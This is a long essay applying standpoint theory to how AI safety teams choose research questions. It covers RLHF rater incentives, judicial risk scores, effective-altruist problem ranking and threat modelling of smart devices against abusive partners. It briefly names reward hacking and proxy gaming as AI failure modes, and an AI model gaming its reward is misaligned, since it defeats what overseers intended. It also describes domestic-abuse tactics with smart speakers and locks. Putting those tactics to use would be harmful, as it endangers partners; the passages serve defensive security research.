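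Kai Milanovich, who defended the achievement thesis in 2025, raises this kind of difficulty. Propaganda, advertising and pseudoscience reach marginalized people too. The stereotypes of Black domestic servants that Collins studied, for example, shaped how Black women thought of themselves as well as how their employers saw them. A leader who simply passes on the majority view can't challenge it. *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson 2026) quotes Milanovich's definition of a standpoint as "a political analysis of a (set of) social location(s)". The analysis explains how people in a given position came to believe what they do, and it stays open to revision. Milanovich thinks this openness answers Bright's fear of a party line.

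Milanovich's main example is close to Elliot's visitor at the stairs. A student who uses a wheelchair can tell her college which doors lack an automatic button, and this takes no struggle. If she works on the problem with other people, she may begin to ask about more than the college's doors, for example if she finds that trans students need the same kind of safe, accessible bathroom as she does, or that the trouble starts with the city's buses.

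For example, a team might study software that stops welfare payments when it detects possible fraud. On Bright's view, the team should ask a random sample of claimants whether, say, wrongful stoppages should be studied before late payments. About 400 answers would be enough to estimate how claimants as a whole would vote, to within 5 percentage points. On Milanovich's view, the team should go to claimants who have organized, compared their letters and worked out which events set off a stoppage.

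If the team writes the propositions that people vote on, the answers can't contain a problem that the team has never heard of. This is a serious limit for Harding, who wants the questions to come from marginalized lives. Organized critics can supply those questions, but they may care about things that most claimants do not. The team could sensibly get questions from the critics first, then survey everyone else about which ones matter. Where the critics and the survey respondents disagree, the team should report the disagreement and try to explain it.

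Either route can fail if the team hears only from people who are easy to reach. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has criticized the habit of deferring to whichever marginalized person happens to be present. In Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he argues that this habit caricatures marginalized people and gives disproportionate power to the elite members of oppressed groups. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz 2020) describes Táíwò's unease when people in professional settings ask him, a member of an elite, to speak for poor Black people. An AI company that invites one professor onto an advisory board has the same problem, even if she is excellent, because she got onto the board partly by having a life unlike the lives the company wants to learn about.

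### Can outsiders achieve a standpoint?

Most people who choose AI safety research questions will not belong to the groups whose lives they start from. If reaching a standpoint takes work, perhaps outsiders can do that work too. Larson argues that allies can. Larson uses "ally" to mean a privileged person who knows that a group is oppressed, talks with and listens to some of its members, and acts on what they say to improve the group's position.

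Larson uses a case from the philosopher Lidal Dror. Jane is white and Chloe is Black. Both are social scientists and activists, and they know equally well the history of racism in the United States and how it works today. Jane has also listened to many Black people talk about their lives. Dror grants that only Chloe knows what it feels like to be oppressed as a Black person, but he denies that this alone gives her a better understanding of how racism operates. Larson concludes that Jane can have a standpoint, and adds that Chloe's experience may still count for more when the two disagree about what to do.

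The example shows that an outsider could in principle learn enough, but not how often outsiders do, because it simply stipulates that Jane has learned everything she needs. Collins is more cautious in a passage that Harding quotes, writing that other groups can help develop Black feminist thought but cannot produce it without Black women. That seems the better rule for a research team, because it keeps the people most likely to notice outsiders' misunderstandings on the team.

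### When marginalized groups want different things

Harding's method requires people to start from several marginalized lives, which she accepts are "in many ways in conflict with each other". She says anthropologists, negotiators, domestic workers and mothers already do this. In one of her examples, women have to accept lower wages than men in the same industry. Employers can then fire men and hire women in their place, which gives the men a reason to resent the women. Someone who starts from both sets of lives will ask who profits from the difference in wages.

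An invented case shows how this might work in AI. A platform uses a language model to screen 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 1,000 are abusive and 9,000 are harmless messages in a minority dialect, which the filter often misclassifies as abuse. The loose setting blocks 700 abusive messages and 270 harmless dialect ones, while the strict setting blocks 900 and 1,080. The strict setting therefore blocks 200 more abusive messages and 810 more harmless ones. The strict setting also hurts sex educators, whose lessons share a lot of vocabulary with sexual harassment.

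Targets of harassment have good reason to want the strict setting, and the other two groups have good reason to oppose it. The result of a majority vote would depend on whom the team allowed to vote. The strict setting would win if targets of harassment outnumbered the others, but a team that had set out to study dialect speakers would have polled only them and probably found a majority against it.

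Harding would use the conflict to find questions about the company. Why does one setting apply to every user? Did the people who labelled the dialect messages speak the dialect? Why must someone who receives threats rely on a filter, when the platform could let her choose who may write to her? Dialect speakers who are themselves targets of harassment would be a good place to begin, since they lose something under either setting.

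Answering some of these questions could reduce the conflict. Better-labelled dialect data, for example, might reduce the wrongful blocks without letting more abuse through. But some trade-off will probably remain, and the company has to choose a setting tonight. Harding's method includes no rule for that choice. Dewey's proposal would give each group a share in making it, but it includes no way to decide how many deleted lessons are as bad as one threat.

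### Three ways to choose a starting point in AI

The criteria that follow are illustrations. They adapt ideas from Harding, Dewey and Collins to AI, and they are untested.

A team can start from the people who bear a system's errors, which means listing the ways the system can go wrong and whom each error would hurt. When fraud-detection software makes a false accusation, the claimant may lose the rent money while the agency loses a little staff time, so the claimant has more reason to find out why it happened. This criterion misses people who never learn that an error occurred, such as a job applicant whose application was discarded by software. It also misses people whom a system harms by working correctly, such as a dissident whom a camera accurately identifies. It doesn't narrow the choice when an error would harm everyone, as in the worst cases of loss of control. It does include bystanders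 whom an AI agent harms while working for someone else, but the team won't find them on any list of users.

Researchers could also start from the lives of the people who label the system's data. Data workers resemble Collins's "outsider within" because they read the developer's instructions and see the examples that fit none of the categories, but have little say over either. They can often tell which rule is unworkable long before an engineer notices a strange score. But they see only one stage of the process, and may live thousands of miles from the people whom the finished system will be used to judge. Belonging to an affected group does not by itself give a worker a standpoint. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent the best-informed workers from talking to researchers.

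The third criterion is who cannot opt out. Customers who dislike a chatbot can leave, and the company will see usage fall. Prisoners, schoolchildren, welfare claimants and employees under automated supervision can't leave, so their dissatisfaction doesn't show up in usage figures and someone has to ask them about it. But this criterion leaves out people who would like to use a system and can't, perhaps because it works badly in their language. It also leaves out people who freely chose a product and were harmed by it, including users who have grown dependent on a chatbot for company.

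A team that applies all three will get a list of positions but will still have to find people who occupy them. It will also have drawn up the list from its own position, the difficulty Harding admitted in her endnote. An easy way to check the list is to show it to the first group the team consults and ask who is missing.

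## Choosing research problems and examining how the field chooses them

Once a team knows whose lives to start from, it still has to turn those people's problems into research questions. When a claimant's benefits stop, she and her landlord both have problems, but neither problem is yet a project that a laboratory could fund. Harding describes how to get from a problem to a project in general terms, and Smith mostly shows it by example. The steps below put their advice in an illustrative, untested order that an AI safety team could follow.

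1. Collect accounts of a life from the people who live it, in their own words. A team that arrives with a questionnaire about "AI harms" will hear about whatever it already counts as an AI harm.
2. List the difficulties in those accounts, including the ones people mention in passing because they no longer expect anyone to fix them.
3. Trace each difficulty to the institution or design decision that causes it.
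4. Phrase a question about the cause that could have more than one answer.
5. Name the assumption in the field that the question contradicts.
6. Check whether existing work already asks it.

The third step takes the most work. Like Wylie's factory worker, people often can't see the cause of their own difficulty, so the team has to investigate, and it may find that the obvious cause is not the real one. The fourth step matters for a similar reason. If the team will only accept the answer that the institution is at fault, it is campaigning, which may be worth doing but isn't research. The sixth step is not in Harding, and is included because a team using the method can spend some effort reaching a question that specialists have been asking for years.

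### Turning the risk score on the judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release them, with or without conditions such as bail. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated score for the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Much of the debate about these scores concerned whether they treated Black and white defendants alike. Barabas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Studying up* that researchers on algorithmic fairness should turn their questions toward the people who hold authority in the courts. In the early 1970s, the anthropologist Laura Nader had urged her own discipline to study up in this way.

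A defendant who can't afford bail is in jail because of an amount that a judge chose, so the team built a model that made predictions about judges. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, an unsigned account, describes how they built it. The model predicted a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, rather than a defendant's "failure to appear" as ordinary tools do. The team defined a failure to adhere as any bail decision after which a person stayed in jail for more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later.

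Courts record the age, marital status and education of defendants but not of judges, so the team looked up the judges' details online by hand. They tried several kinds of model and kept the one that performed best, a type police forces had used to predict crime.

The model scored 79 per cent on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. This means that if you pick one decision that led to a long detention and one that did not, the model rates the first as riskier 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This score can't properly be compared with the 66.4 and 65 per cent reported for two well-known tools for scoring defendants, though the account describes it as a substantial improvement on them. The 65 per cent is a different measure, the share of predictions that were correct, and the tools predict different events in different data. The 48-hour definition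 is also too broad, since someone may still be in jail on the third day because another court wants them or a relative is slow to bring the money. "Failure to adhere" is about as loaded a label as "high risk", perhaps partly on purpose.

According to the account, the original study stopped because the state decided it was too politically risky to let researchers use its data to study judges. The team later reused the data for the model.

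Other researchers have since studied judges too, though not necessarily because of this project. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* compares judges who often follow the software with judges who seldom do. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, and the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the software more. The factors the researchers observed, such as a judge's age or previous job, explained only about half of the variation between judges. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), for which Esthappan interviewed judges in four large urban courts, suggests that the scores alone do not determine what happens partly because judges use them strategically, in hearings that last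 two to five minutes.

The question about judges was a good one, since a great deal of jail time seems to depend on them. Studying up helps researchers decide where to look, but they may not like what they find. RAND's answer is awkward for critics of the software because it suggests that judges who ignored the scores jailed more people for no visible gain in safety.

### A worked example: the people who rate AI answers

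Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way of shaping a language model once it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In the most common version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

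$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters split evenly, the two scores are equal.

The rater and numbers in this example are fictional, though several of her working conditions are real. She works from home in Manila, through a contractor, and has to finish 30 comparisons an hour at 10 cents each. Some comparisons are checks for which the company has already chosen the right answer, and she can't tell which. If she fails too many, the contractor sends her less work.

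*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies often pay raters per example, and that about half the raters on a 2022 OpenAI project came from the Philippines or Bangladesh. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that on the same project, OpenAI applied a "soft" rejection to raters who agreed with the designers less than 75 per cent of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions another project that used a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, did not filter raters for agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

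She has two minutes to check a medical claim, which is too short. She is supposed to pick the less harmful answer, but the instructions don't specify whose idea of harm to use. She got the job by agreeing with the company, and she loses money when she says that a check is wrong.

The time pressure comes from the price in the contract. The other difficulties come from a decision about what the ratings are for, which the company may never have made explicitly. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Testing raters against the designers' answers makes sense if their job is to copy the designers, but if they are there to show what other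 people think, it discards that evidence.

OpenAI's researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so by that standard a rater who disagreed with them had made a mistake. A company that advertises its model as reflecting human values can't judge raters by its researchers' preferences.

When raters lose work for disagreeing with a checker, does the reward model learn their own judgments of the answers or their guesses about the checker's judgments?

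Suppose our rater sees a direct answer and a cautious one. She thinks the direct answer is better, but is 80 per cent sure that the company prefers the cautious one. One comparison in 20 is a check, and failing a check costs her about $2 in lost work. Her expected loss is 8 cents (0.05 × 0.8 × $2) if she picks the direct answer and 2 cents if she picks the cautious one. Picking the answer she thinks is better therefore costs her an expected 6 cents of the 10 she earns for the comparison.

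Now suppose that 60 per cent of raters privately prefer the direct answer, but half of those pick the cautious one to be safe. The effect on the data is as follows:

| | Everyone honest | Half of the majority plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the direct answer | 60% | 30% |
| Score of the direct answer minus the cautious one | +0.41 | −0.85 |
| Chance that two random raters agree | 52% | 58% |

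The ranking has reversed, yet agreement between raters, the usual sign of good data, has increased. Hiring more raters on the same terms would not help, for the same reason that adding survey teams did not improve the leisure estimates.

A team could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning raters to either penalties or flat hourly pay, giving both groups the same comparisons, and training a reward model on each group's choices. Afterwards, it would also ask the raters anonymously which answers they really thought were better. If the two reward models rank answers in the same way, the worry is unfounded.

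Casper and colleagues write an equation for a rater's response as a function of the person, the example and random noise, with no term for the employer. They acknowledge that the equation leaves things out, and they are describing the field's usual practice of treating disagreement between raters as noise.

**How much of this is new?** Less than one might hope:

| What the rater finds hard | On Casper and colleagues' list in 2023? |
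|---|---|
| Too little time | Yes. Pay per example rewards cutting corners, and different raters can make the same mistakes |
| Unclear whose standard to use | Partly. They call the choice of instructions arbitrary and say nobody has published research on its effects |
| Hired for agreeing | Yes. They suspect it helps explain political bias in trained models |
| Losing work for disagreeing | Not as a separate problem |

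The later papers *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) come closer. Both study how to monitor and pay raters, and both note that preference data has no true labels to check against. But they address the company's question of how to get better data out of the workers, not the rater's question of what the checking does to the data.

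Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether the responses are preferences at all. People often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But filtering for inconsistency would not catch our rater, because someone who always guesses what the checker wants can be very consistent.

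The procedure has therefore produced one narrow question that the existing lists seem to miss, and several that machine learning researchers had already found without it. This is a modest result, but the narrow question is testable and could matter to anyone who relies on reward models.

The question may also be going out of date. Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and Coyne cites early studies in which these did about as well as people or better, at much lower cost. But if developers choose an AI rater because it agrees with human ratings, any effect the penalties had on those ratings would carry over to the AI rater's, and the question would still apply in a different form.

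### Ranking by importance, tractability and neglectedness

A researcher with a new question still has to decide whether to drop something else for it. Many people in AI safety would decide with a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement as a heavy influence on the field's direction. The method scores a problem on its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. In a common version, the three scores multiply:

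$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The terms in the middle cancel, so the arithmetic is sound. Background assumptions come in with the numbers.

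Neglectedness depends on where the ranker draws the boundary of the problem, even though it looks like the most factual of the three. Suppose the world spends $1 million a year on studying how pay affects ratings, and companies spend $500 million on the quality of human feedback. Another $100,000 is a 10 per cent increase for the narrow problem but a 0.02 per cent increase for the broad one, so choosing the broad one cuts the neglectedness score by a factor of 500. The broad problem is also more important, so the difference may largely cancel if the ranker keeps to one boundary throughout. But a ranker who already likes a problem can easily take its importance from the broad version and its neglectedness from the narrow one without noticing.

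Tractability depends on who will do the work. A machine learning engineer will find the experiment on rater pay tractable and a change to the contractor's terms hopeless, while a union organizer might think the opposite. People who rank problems tend to picture someone with their own training doing the work. This is probably one reason agendas fill up with projects that their writers know how to do, much as the British trials leaned toward drugs.

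Judging how important a research problem is requires a view about whose losses count, over what period, and how likely they are. For catastrophes that have never happened, nobody can get the probability by counting past cases, so it has to come from argument and expert judgment. If most of the experts joined the field because they already thought the probability was high, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

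The method is also limited to ranking problems that are already on a list, so it gives no score to questions that nobody has asked.

There is still a good case for the ranking. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the argument from severity. If AI systems far more capable than people could cause human extinction or subjugation, that possibility outweighs every other problem, and people would have to prevent it in advance because they could not stop it once it had begun. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also argues for beginning early, because adding safety features near the end of a system's development costs more and is sometimes infeasible.

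Skilled labour is also scarce. If a few thousand people can do this research, a year one of them spends studying rater pay takes time from other problems. If people refuse to rank problems, habit, fashion and funders will set their priorities. Outsiders can challenge explicit scores one at a time. For example, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100 can enter that number and see how the ranking changes.

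Harding's example of medical research on infectious disease also supports the severity argument. Extinction would kill the king as well as his slave, so a field that works on preventing it may not be serving only its own members. People at the margins may still have something to add about how it might happen. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a Stanford workshop where the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the formal case for worrying about AI is also a case for wider participation. The formal worry is proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want and sacrifices whatever the stand-in leaves out. If nobody consulted a group when choosing the stand-in, that group's interests are more likely to be left out.

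The two approaches can therefore work in sequence, with Harding's steps adding questions to the list and the scores then ranking them. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the people affected should also set the weights, a view closer to Dewey's proposal. But it would address the unasked questions, which ranking alone can't do.

The ranking also explains less about what the field works on than its critics and defenders tend to assume. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, compares the field's funding with its research and finds that money and scientific attention rarely coincide. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, got about 37 times the attention expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Presumably much of the work happens inside companies, which pay researchers through salaries rather than grants.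 The post also reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. An account of the agenda that mentions only effective altruism would leave out both findings.

### The field as an object of study

Strong reflexivity requires a causal explanation of why a research community holds its beliefs. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues made the best-known attempt for AI safety in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They asked how social, intellectual and organizational practices develop and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

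Ahmed and colleagues begin with a hypothetical student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, adopts the group's ideas about doing the most good, and gets a job at a technology company building language models. In her spare time she reads papers posted on the same community's forums. Nobody has misled her, but her values, career and reading have all come through one network, so she rarely meets a competent person who would choose different problems. Ahmed and colleagues also report that in 2022 a fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for many of the community's projects, and that the community survived the exchange's bankruptcy.

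*Mind the Gap!* shows what such a network can pass on. It traces the field from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five technical problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising systems when human attention is limited, safe exploration, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. All five concern systems doing something their designers did not intend. These problems are useful, but someone who learns the field through them will tend to see the rater in Manila as a source of feedback and her contract as a subject for other researchers.

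Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers often presented as AI safety's opponents. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, most of which have their own reading lists, prizes and patrons. Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show that the belief is false.

The field has offered few substantial replies. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were about how hard the text was to read, and one reader could not find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more considered response. It praises the study's description of the community but objects that the study sets no standards for research quality, so it proposes a code of conduct. Under the code, researchers would document their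 work, share what they produce, and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their claims.

Those are good rules and would make false results easier to catch. They would help much less with choosing problems, because researchers can't check claims about a neglected topic, such as rater pay, until someone makes them.

Journalists and academics have been more balanced about the benefits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities avoided some of academia's problems, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. At the Stanford workshop, Ahmed argued that shared ideology had made the field enviably good at building itself up and spreading information. A community that agreed on less might never have persuaded governments to take AI risk seriously.

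### Reading the field's papers for what they leave undefined

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines alignment papers to find out what researchers take values to be when they say they want AI systems to follow human values. Smart and colleagues started with four highly cited papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that were centrally about value alignment. Two people coded each of the 94.

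They report that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in, and 91 per cent do not identify whose values the system should follow. Preferences are convenient because a rater can express one with a click. But treating them as values relies on assumptions from economics, such as that people's choices reveal what they care about, whereas our rater clicked on what she thought would keep her in work.

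Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The coders agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but two people who each answered "no" for a random 79 per cent of papers would agree about 67 per cent of the time. The coders agreed more often, 86 per cent of the time, on whether values meant preferences or principles, but the sample is a bigger problem for that finding. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them were always likely to be about preferences. The finding describes this line of research well but may not describe alignment research as a whole.

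Smart and colleagues also noticed that some papers describe human raters as unreliable, slow or expensive and replace them with AI models, which they call "alignment without humans". Smart and colleagues worry that this will close off ways for people to contest the values that companies build into their systems. Raters may also be labelled unreliable when they fail a quality check because they disagree with its expected answers for good reasons.

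### Why a statement of position is not enough

Some researchers now include in their papers a positionality statement, a short passage about their race, gender, class or training and how it may have affected the work. A paper on rater pay might include this one: "The first author is a man with a doctorate in machine learning who has never worked as a data rater." This is useful because readers then know to look for mistakes about what rating is like.

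But nearly everyone in the field could write the same sentence, so it can't explain why this author chose this problem and the others did not. It also lists facts without claiming that they caused any decision, so readers have to guess which decisions would have gone differently. And the author can only report the influences he knows about, so he will probably leave out any assumption he shares with all his colleagues.

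The same standard applies to the field's critics. Three of the six people who wrote *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, and Google trains models with the methods they criticize. A positionality statement would record this. Strong reflexivity would also require asking whether Google reviewed the paper, whether the review changed anything, and why the six expected to find economics at the root of the problem. They do acknowledge that the people who coded the papers were not interchangeable, which most such studies do not.

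A record of who proposed a project's question, who funded the work, who could have stopped it, and what the team considered and dropped would help more than a description of its authors. Readers learn more about why there was so little research on judges from the single sentence about a state withdrawing its court data than they could from the researchers' biographies. AI laboratories and funders could go further and publish the proposals they reject each year, with their reasons. Lauer and colleagues could trace the gap in grant funding to the institutes' budgets only because the NIH had kept records of the applications it rejected.

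## Threat modelling that starts from people at risk

Security researchers describe an "evil maid" attack, in which a hotel maid waits until a travelling businessman leaves his room and uses a USB stick to install a fake password prompt on his laptop. Once he has typed in his password, she comes back for his data. Researchers have put a good deal of work into defences against this attack. Słupska (2022), in *Safer (Cyber)Spaces*, asks how often a maid has really threatened a businessman's security, and how often a businessman has threatened a maid's. Hotel workers face a lot of harassment, but there is no comparable literature on defending them.

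Drawing on standpoint theory and citing Harding and Collins, Słupska argues that a threat model reflects the position of whoever creates it. Computer security is the clearest precedent for using Harding's ideas in AI safety, because researchers there have redesigned a technical method, threat modelling, around those ideas and tried it with people at risk.

### STRIDE on a smart speaker

Threat modelling usually starts from a system. Słupska follows a textbook by Adam Shostack that reduces it to four questions: what are you building, what can go wrong with it, what should you do about that, and did you do a decent job? To answer the second question, many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for six kinds of attack. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, apply it to a speaker with a voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo:

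| Kind of attack | What an attacker could do to the speaker |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Give spoken orders as the owner, on some devices with a carefully aimed laser from outside the room |
| Tampering | Disconnect the mute button, or hide a camera in the case |
| Repudiation (making an action deniable) | Edit the log so that someone else seems to have given a command |
| Information disclosure | Listen through the microphone, or read the history of commands |
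| Denial of service | Remove the owner's account, or damage the networking hardware |
| Escalation of privilege (gaining extra powers) | Install fake firmware, or guess the owner's password |

The analyst can then rank the threats with a second Microsoft tool, DREAD, which scores each one from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and adds up the scores. If the analyst takes "affected users" to mean the people hit by a single attack, a man spying on his wife will score 1 on that measure because the attack affects one person.

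### When the attacker has a key

The August smart lock, which opens from a phone app, shows what this sort of analysis can miss. Its owners can invite people, remove them and read a log of who came and went. Guests can only lock and unlock the door. In 2017 Fuller and colleagues found a flaw in how the lock removes owners. Suppose Alice makes Bob an owner and later removes him while she is away from home. If Bob has put his phone in airplane mode, the lock doesn't receive the message removing him and keeps letting him in until Alice returns. A bug also seems to keep his visits out of the log.

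Fuller and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter in practice. They reasoned that a malicious Bob could have removed Alice first, and that Alice should not make anyone an owner whom she doesn't "trust immensely". Słupska replies that if Bob can shut Alice out of her own home with one tap, that is another threat and not a reason to ignore the first. Słupska also points out that people do trust their partners immensely until the relationship ends.

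Fuller and colleagues had considered Bob, but none of the smart home security analyses that Słupska reviewed mentioned an abusive partner or family member. Słupska searched an academic database and kept the 40 relevant papers that other researchers had cited. Sixteen papers named attackers, 29 in all, including seven remote hackers, two burglars and an arsonist. Seven papers discussed "insiders", but these were employees of the company that sells or runs the device. One discussed a "malicious user", who was a threat to the manufacturer.

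The count is informative, but its scope is narrow. The other 24 papers specified no attacker at all, so it is less significant that they don't mention partners. A search for "security analysis" will also tend to miss work from neighbouring fields, where some researchers were already studying domestic abuse.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known example. The researchers held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks they heard about took no special skill. They coined the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) for the typical attacker. He logs in as an ordinary user, often with a password he already knew or forced his partner to reveal, and does only what the menus and buttons allow, so he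 doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the software.

In 47 accounts, abusers tracked someone with ordinary location services such as "Find My Phone". Twenty-eight participants described victims who had handed over their passwords while the relationship was still good, to prove they could be trusted. One survivor had kept a journal of the abuse on her phone. Her abuser told her the phone needed an update, forced her to reveal the password and deleted the journal.

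Standard security advice sometimes made things worse. Two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to a trusted phone at login, is usually a good defence. But a case manager described an abuser who had taken over a woman's Facebook account and registered his own number for the codes, so she could no longer log in without a code sent to his phone.

This evidence has limits. All the survivors were women, nearly all had left the abuser, and all had reached a support centre. They could describe only the attacks they had noticed. Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had installed spyware, but Freed and colleagues heard of only three confirmed cases. Some attacks that looked simple may have been more sophisticated, and in some cases of suspected spyware the abuser may have just used a shared password.

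### HARMS on the same speaker

Słupska and Leonie Tanczer drew on interviews like these to build a threat model with five forms of abuse:

- ownership-based access, where the abuser legally owns the device or account
- compromise of an account or device
- harmful messages
- exposure of private information
- gaslighting, or making someone doubt their own memory or sanity

With a smart lock, for example, an abuser can gaslight his partner by unlocking the door just before she gets home, so that she thinks she forgot to lock it.

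According to Turk and colleagues, STRIDE covers only two of the five, account compromise and exposure of information. To fill the gap, they offer a checklist called HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. Each heading comes with plain questions, such as whether one user can restrict what another can do.

An abuser could use the smart speaker to harass his partner with threatening messages that it reads aloud, or with alarms set for the middle of the night. Anyone within earshot can access the owner's account to send messages or buy things. Whoever sets up the speaker can restrict other adults by registering them as children and turning on parental controls. An abuser can also manipulate his partner by deleting her alarms and appointments until she believes she is hopelessly disorganized. He can keep her under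 surveillance with the "drop-in" feature, which lets him call the speaker and listen to the room without anyone picking up.

The two analyses overlap, but each includes attacks that the other leaves out:

| Only in the HARMS analysis | Only in the STRIDE analysis | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening messages read aloud | Laser commands from outside | Listening to the room |
| Loud music and night alarms | A disconnected mute button or hidden camera | Reading the history of commands |
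| Adults registered as children | Fake firmware | Acting through the owner's account |

Turk and colleagues recommend using both checklists, which is sensible. But their comparison doesn't show that the new headings made the difference. They matched four of the five HARMS headings, all except harassment, to headings in STRIDE. The same three people also did both analyses, with domestic abuse already in mind. Their STRIDE analysis even includes an attacker who hides his actions to gaslight other users, although elsewhere in the paper they say gaslighting fits none of the older frameworks.

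Much of the difference probably comes from which attacker the analyst pictures. An analyst who uses STRIDE with a controlling husband in mind will find many of the threats they would find with HARMS, but nothing in STRIDE prompts them to think of him. One could test this by giving each checklist to a dozen teams who have never worked on abuse and comparing the threats they list.

### Letting people name their own threats

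Słupska was dissatisfied with the threat model of the lock, even though she had helped to make it. The researchers had drawn on interviews with survivors, but had still decided for themselves what could go wrong. They had also started from a device, so most of the solutions they found were changes to the device. Słupska and her collaborators then developed participatory threat modelling, in which people who are not security experts say what they want to protect and from whom.

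In 2020, a group called Reconfigure ran eight workshops for about 90 people. It asked participants which parts of their digital presence were most important to protect, what made them feel threatened online, when they had last felt unsafe, and which parts of their digital security they would like to improve (Reconfigure Network, 2021). Volunteers, who were told to avoid "techsplaining", then helped participants change their settings.

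*Participatory Threat Modelling* (Słupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) reports that people mentioned stolen passwords and bank fraud, but many worried more about their reputations and relationships. One said that being publicly shamed was a bigger worry than losing money. A trans participant came from a country that doesn't allow people to change their legal name to match their gender, so their online bank used their old name and every payment could out them. A bank's security team could stop every fraudulent payment without noticing this problem, because the system was working as designed.

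Recruitment went less well. The organizers used fliers, newsletters and social media, and told people they needed no expertise. The people who came were mostly well educated and fairly comfortable with technology, rather like the organizers, who blamed this on their own networks and the urban venues. They could not say exactly how skewed the group was, because they had not asked about class, disability or education, and they asked about race only in the last three workshops. They also admitted that participants had no part in designing the study.

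### What the domestic workers were afraid of

For the second stage, Słupska worked with Voice of Domestic Workers, a support group run by and for migrant domestic workers in Britain. *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (Słupska, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes five workshops with 32 workers, most of them cleaners or nannies. Marissa Begonia of Voice of Domestic Workers co-wrote the paper and helped to write the questions and run the discussions. The questions, published for others to reuse, follow the usual order of assets, threats and mitigations, but they include some that a security engineer would be unlikely to ask, such as "What does being safe mean to you?"

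When Słupska and her collaborators asked the workers to rank the threats, they put government surveillance first, scams and harassment second, and employers last. The researchers had expected employers to be the biggest worry, since the workers dealt with them every day. Twenty workers had worked in a home with a camera or another monitoring device, and only seven said they had not.

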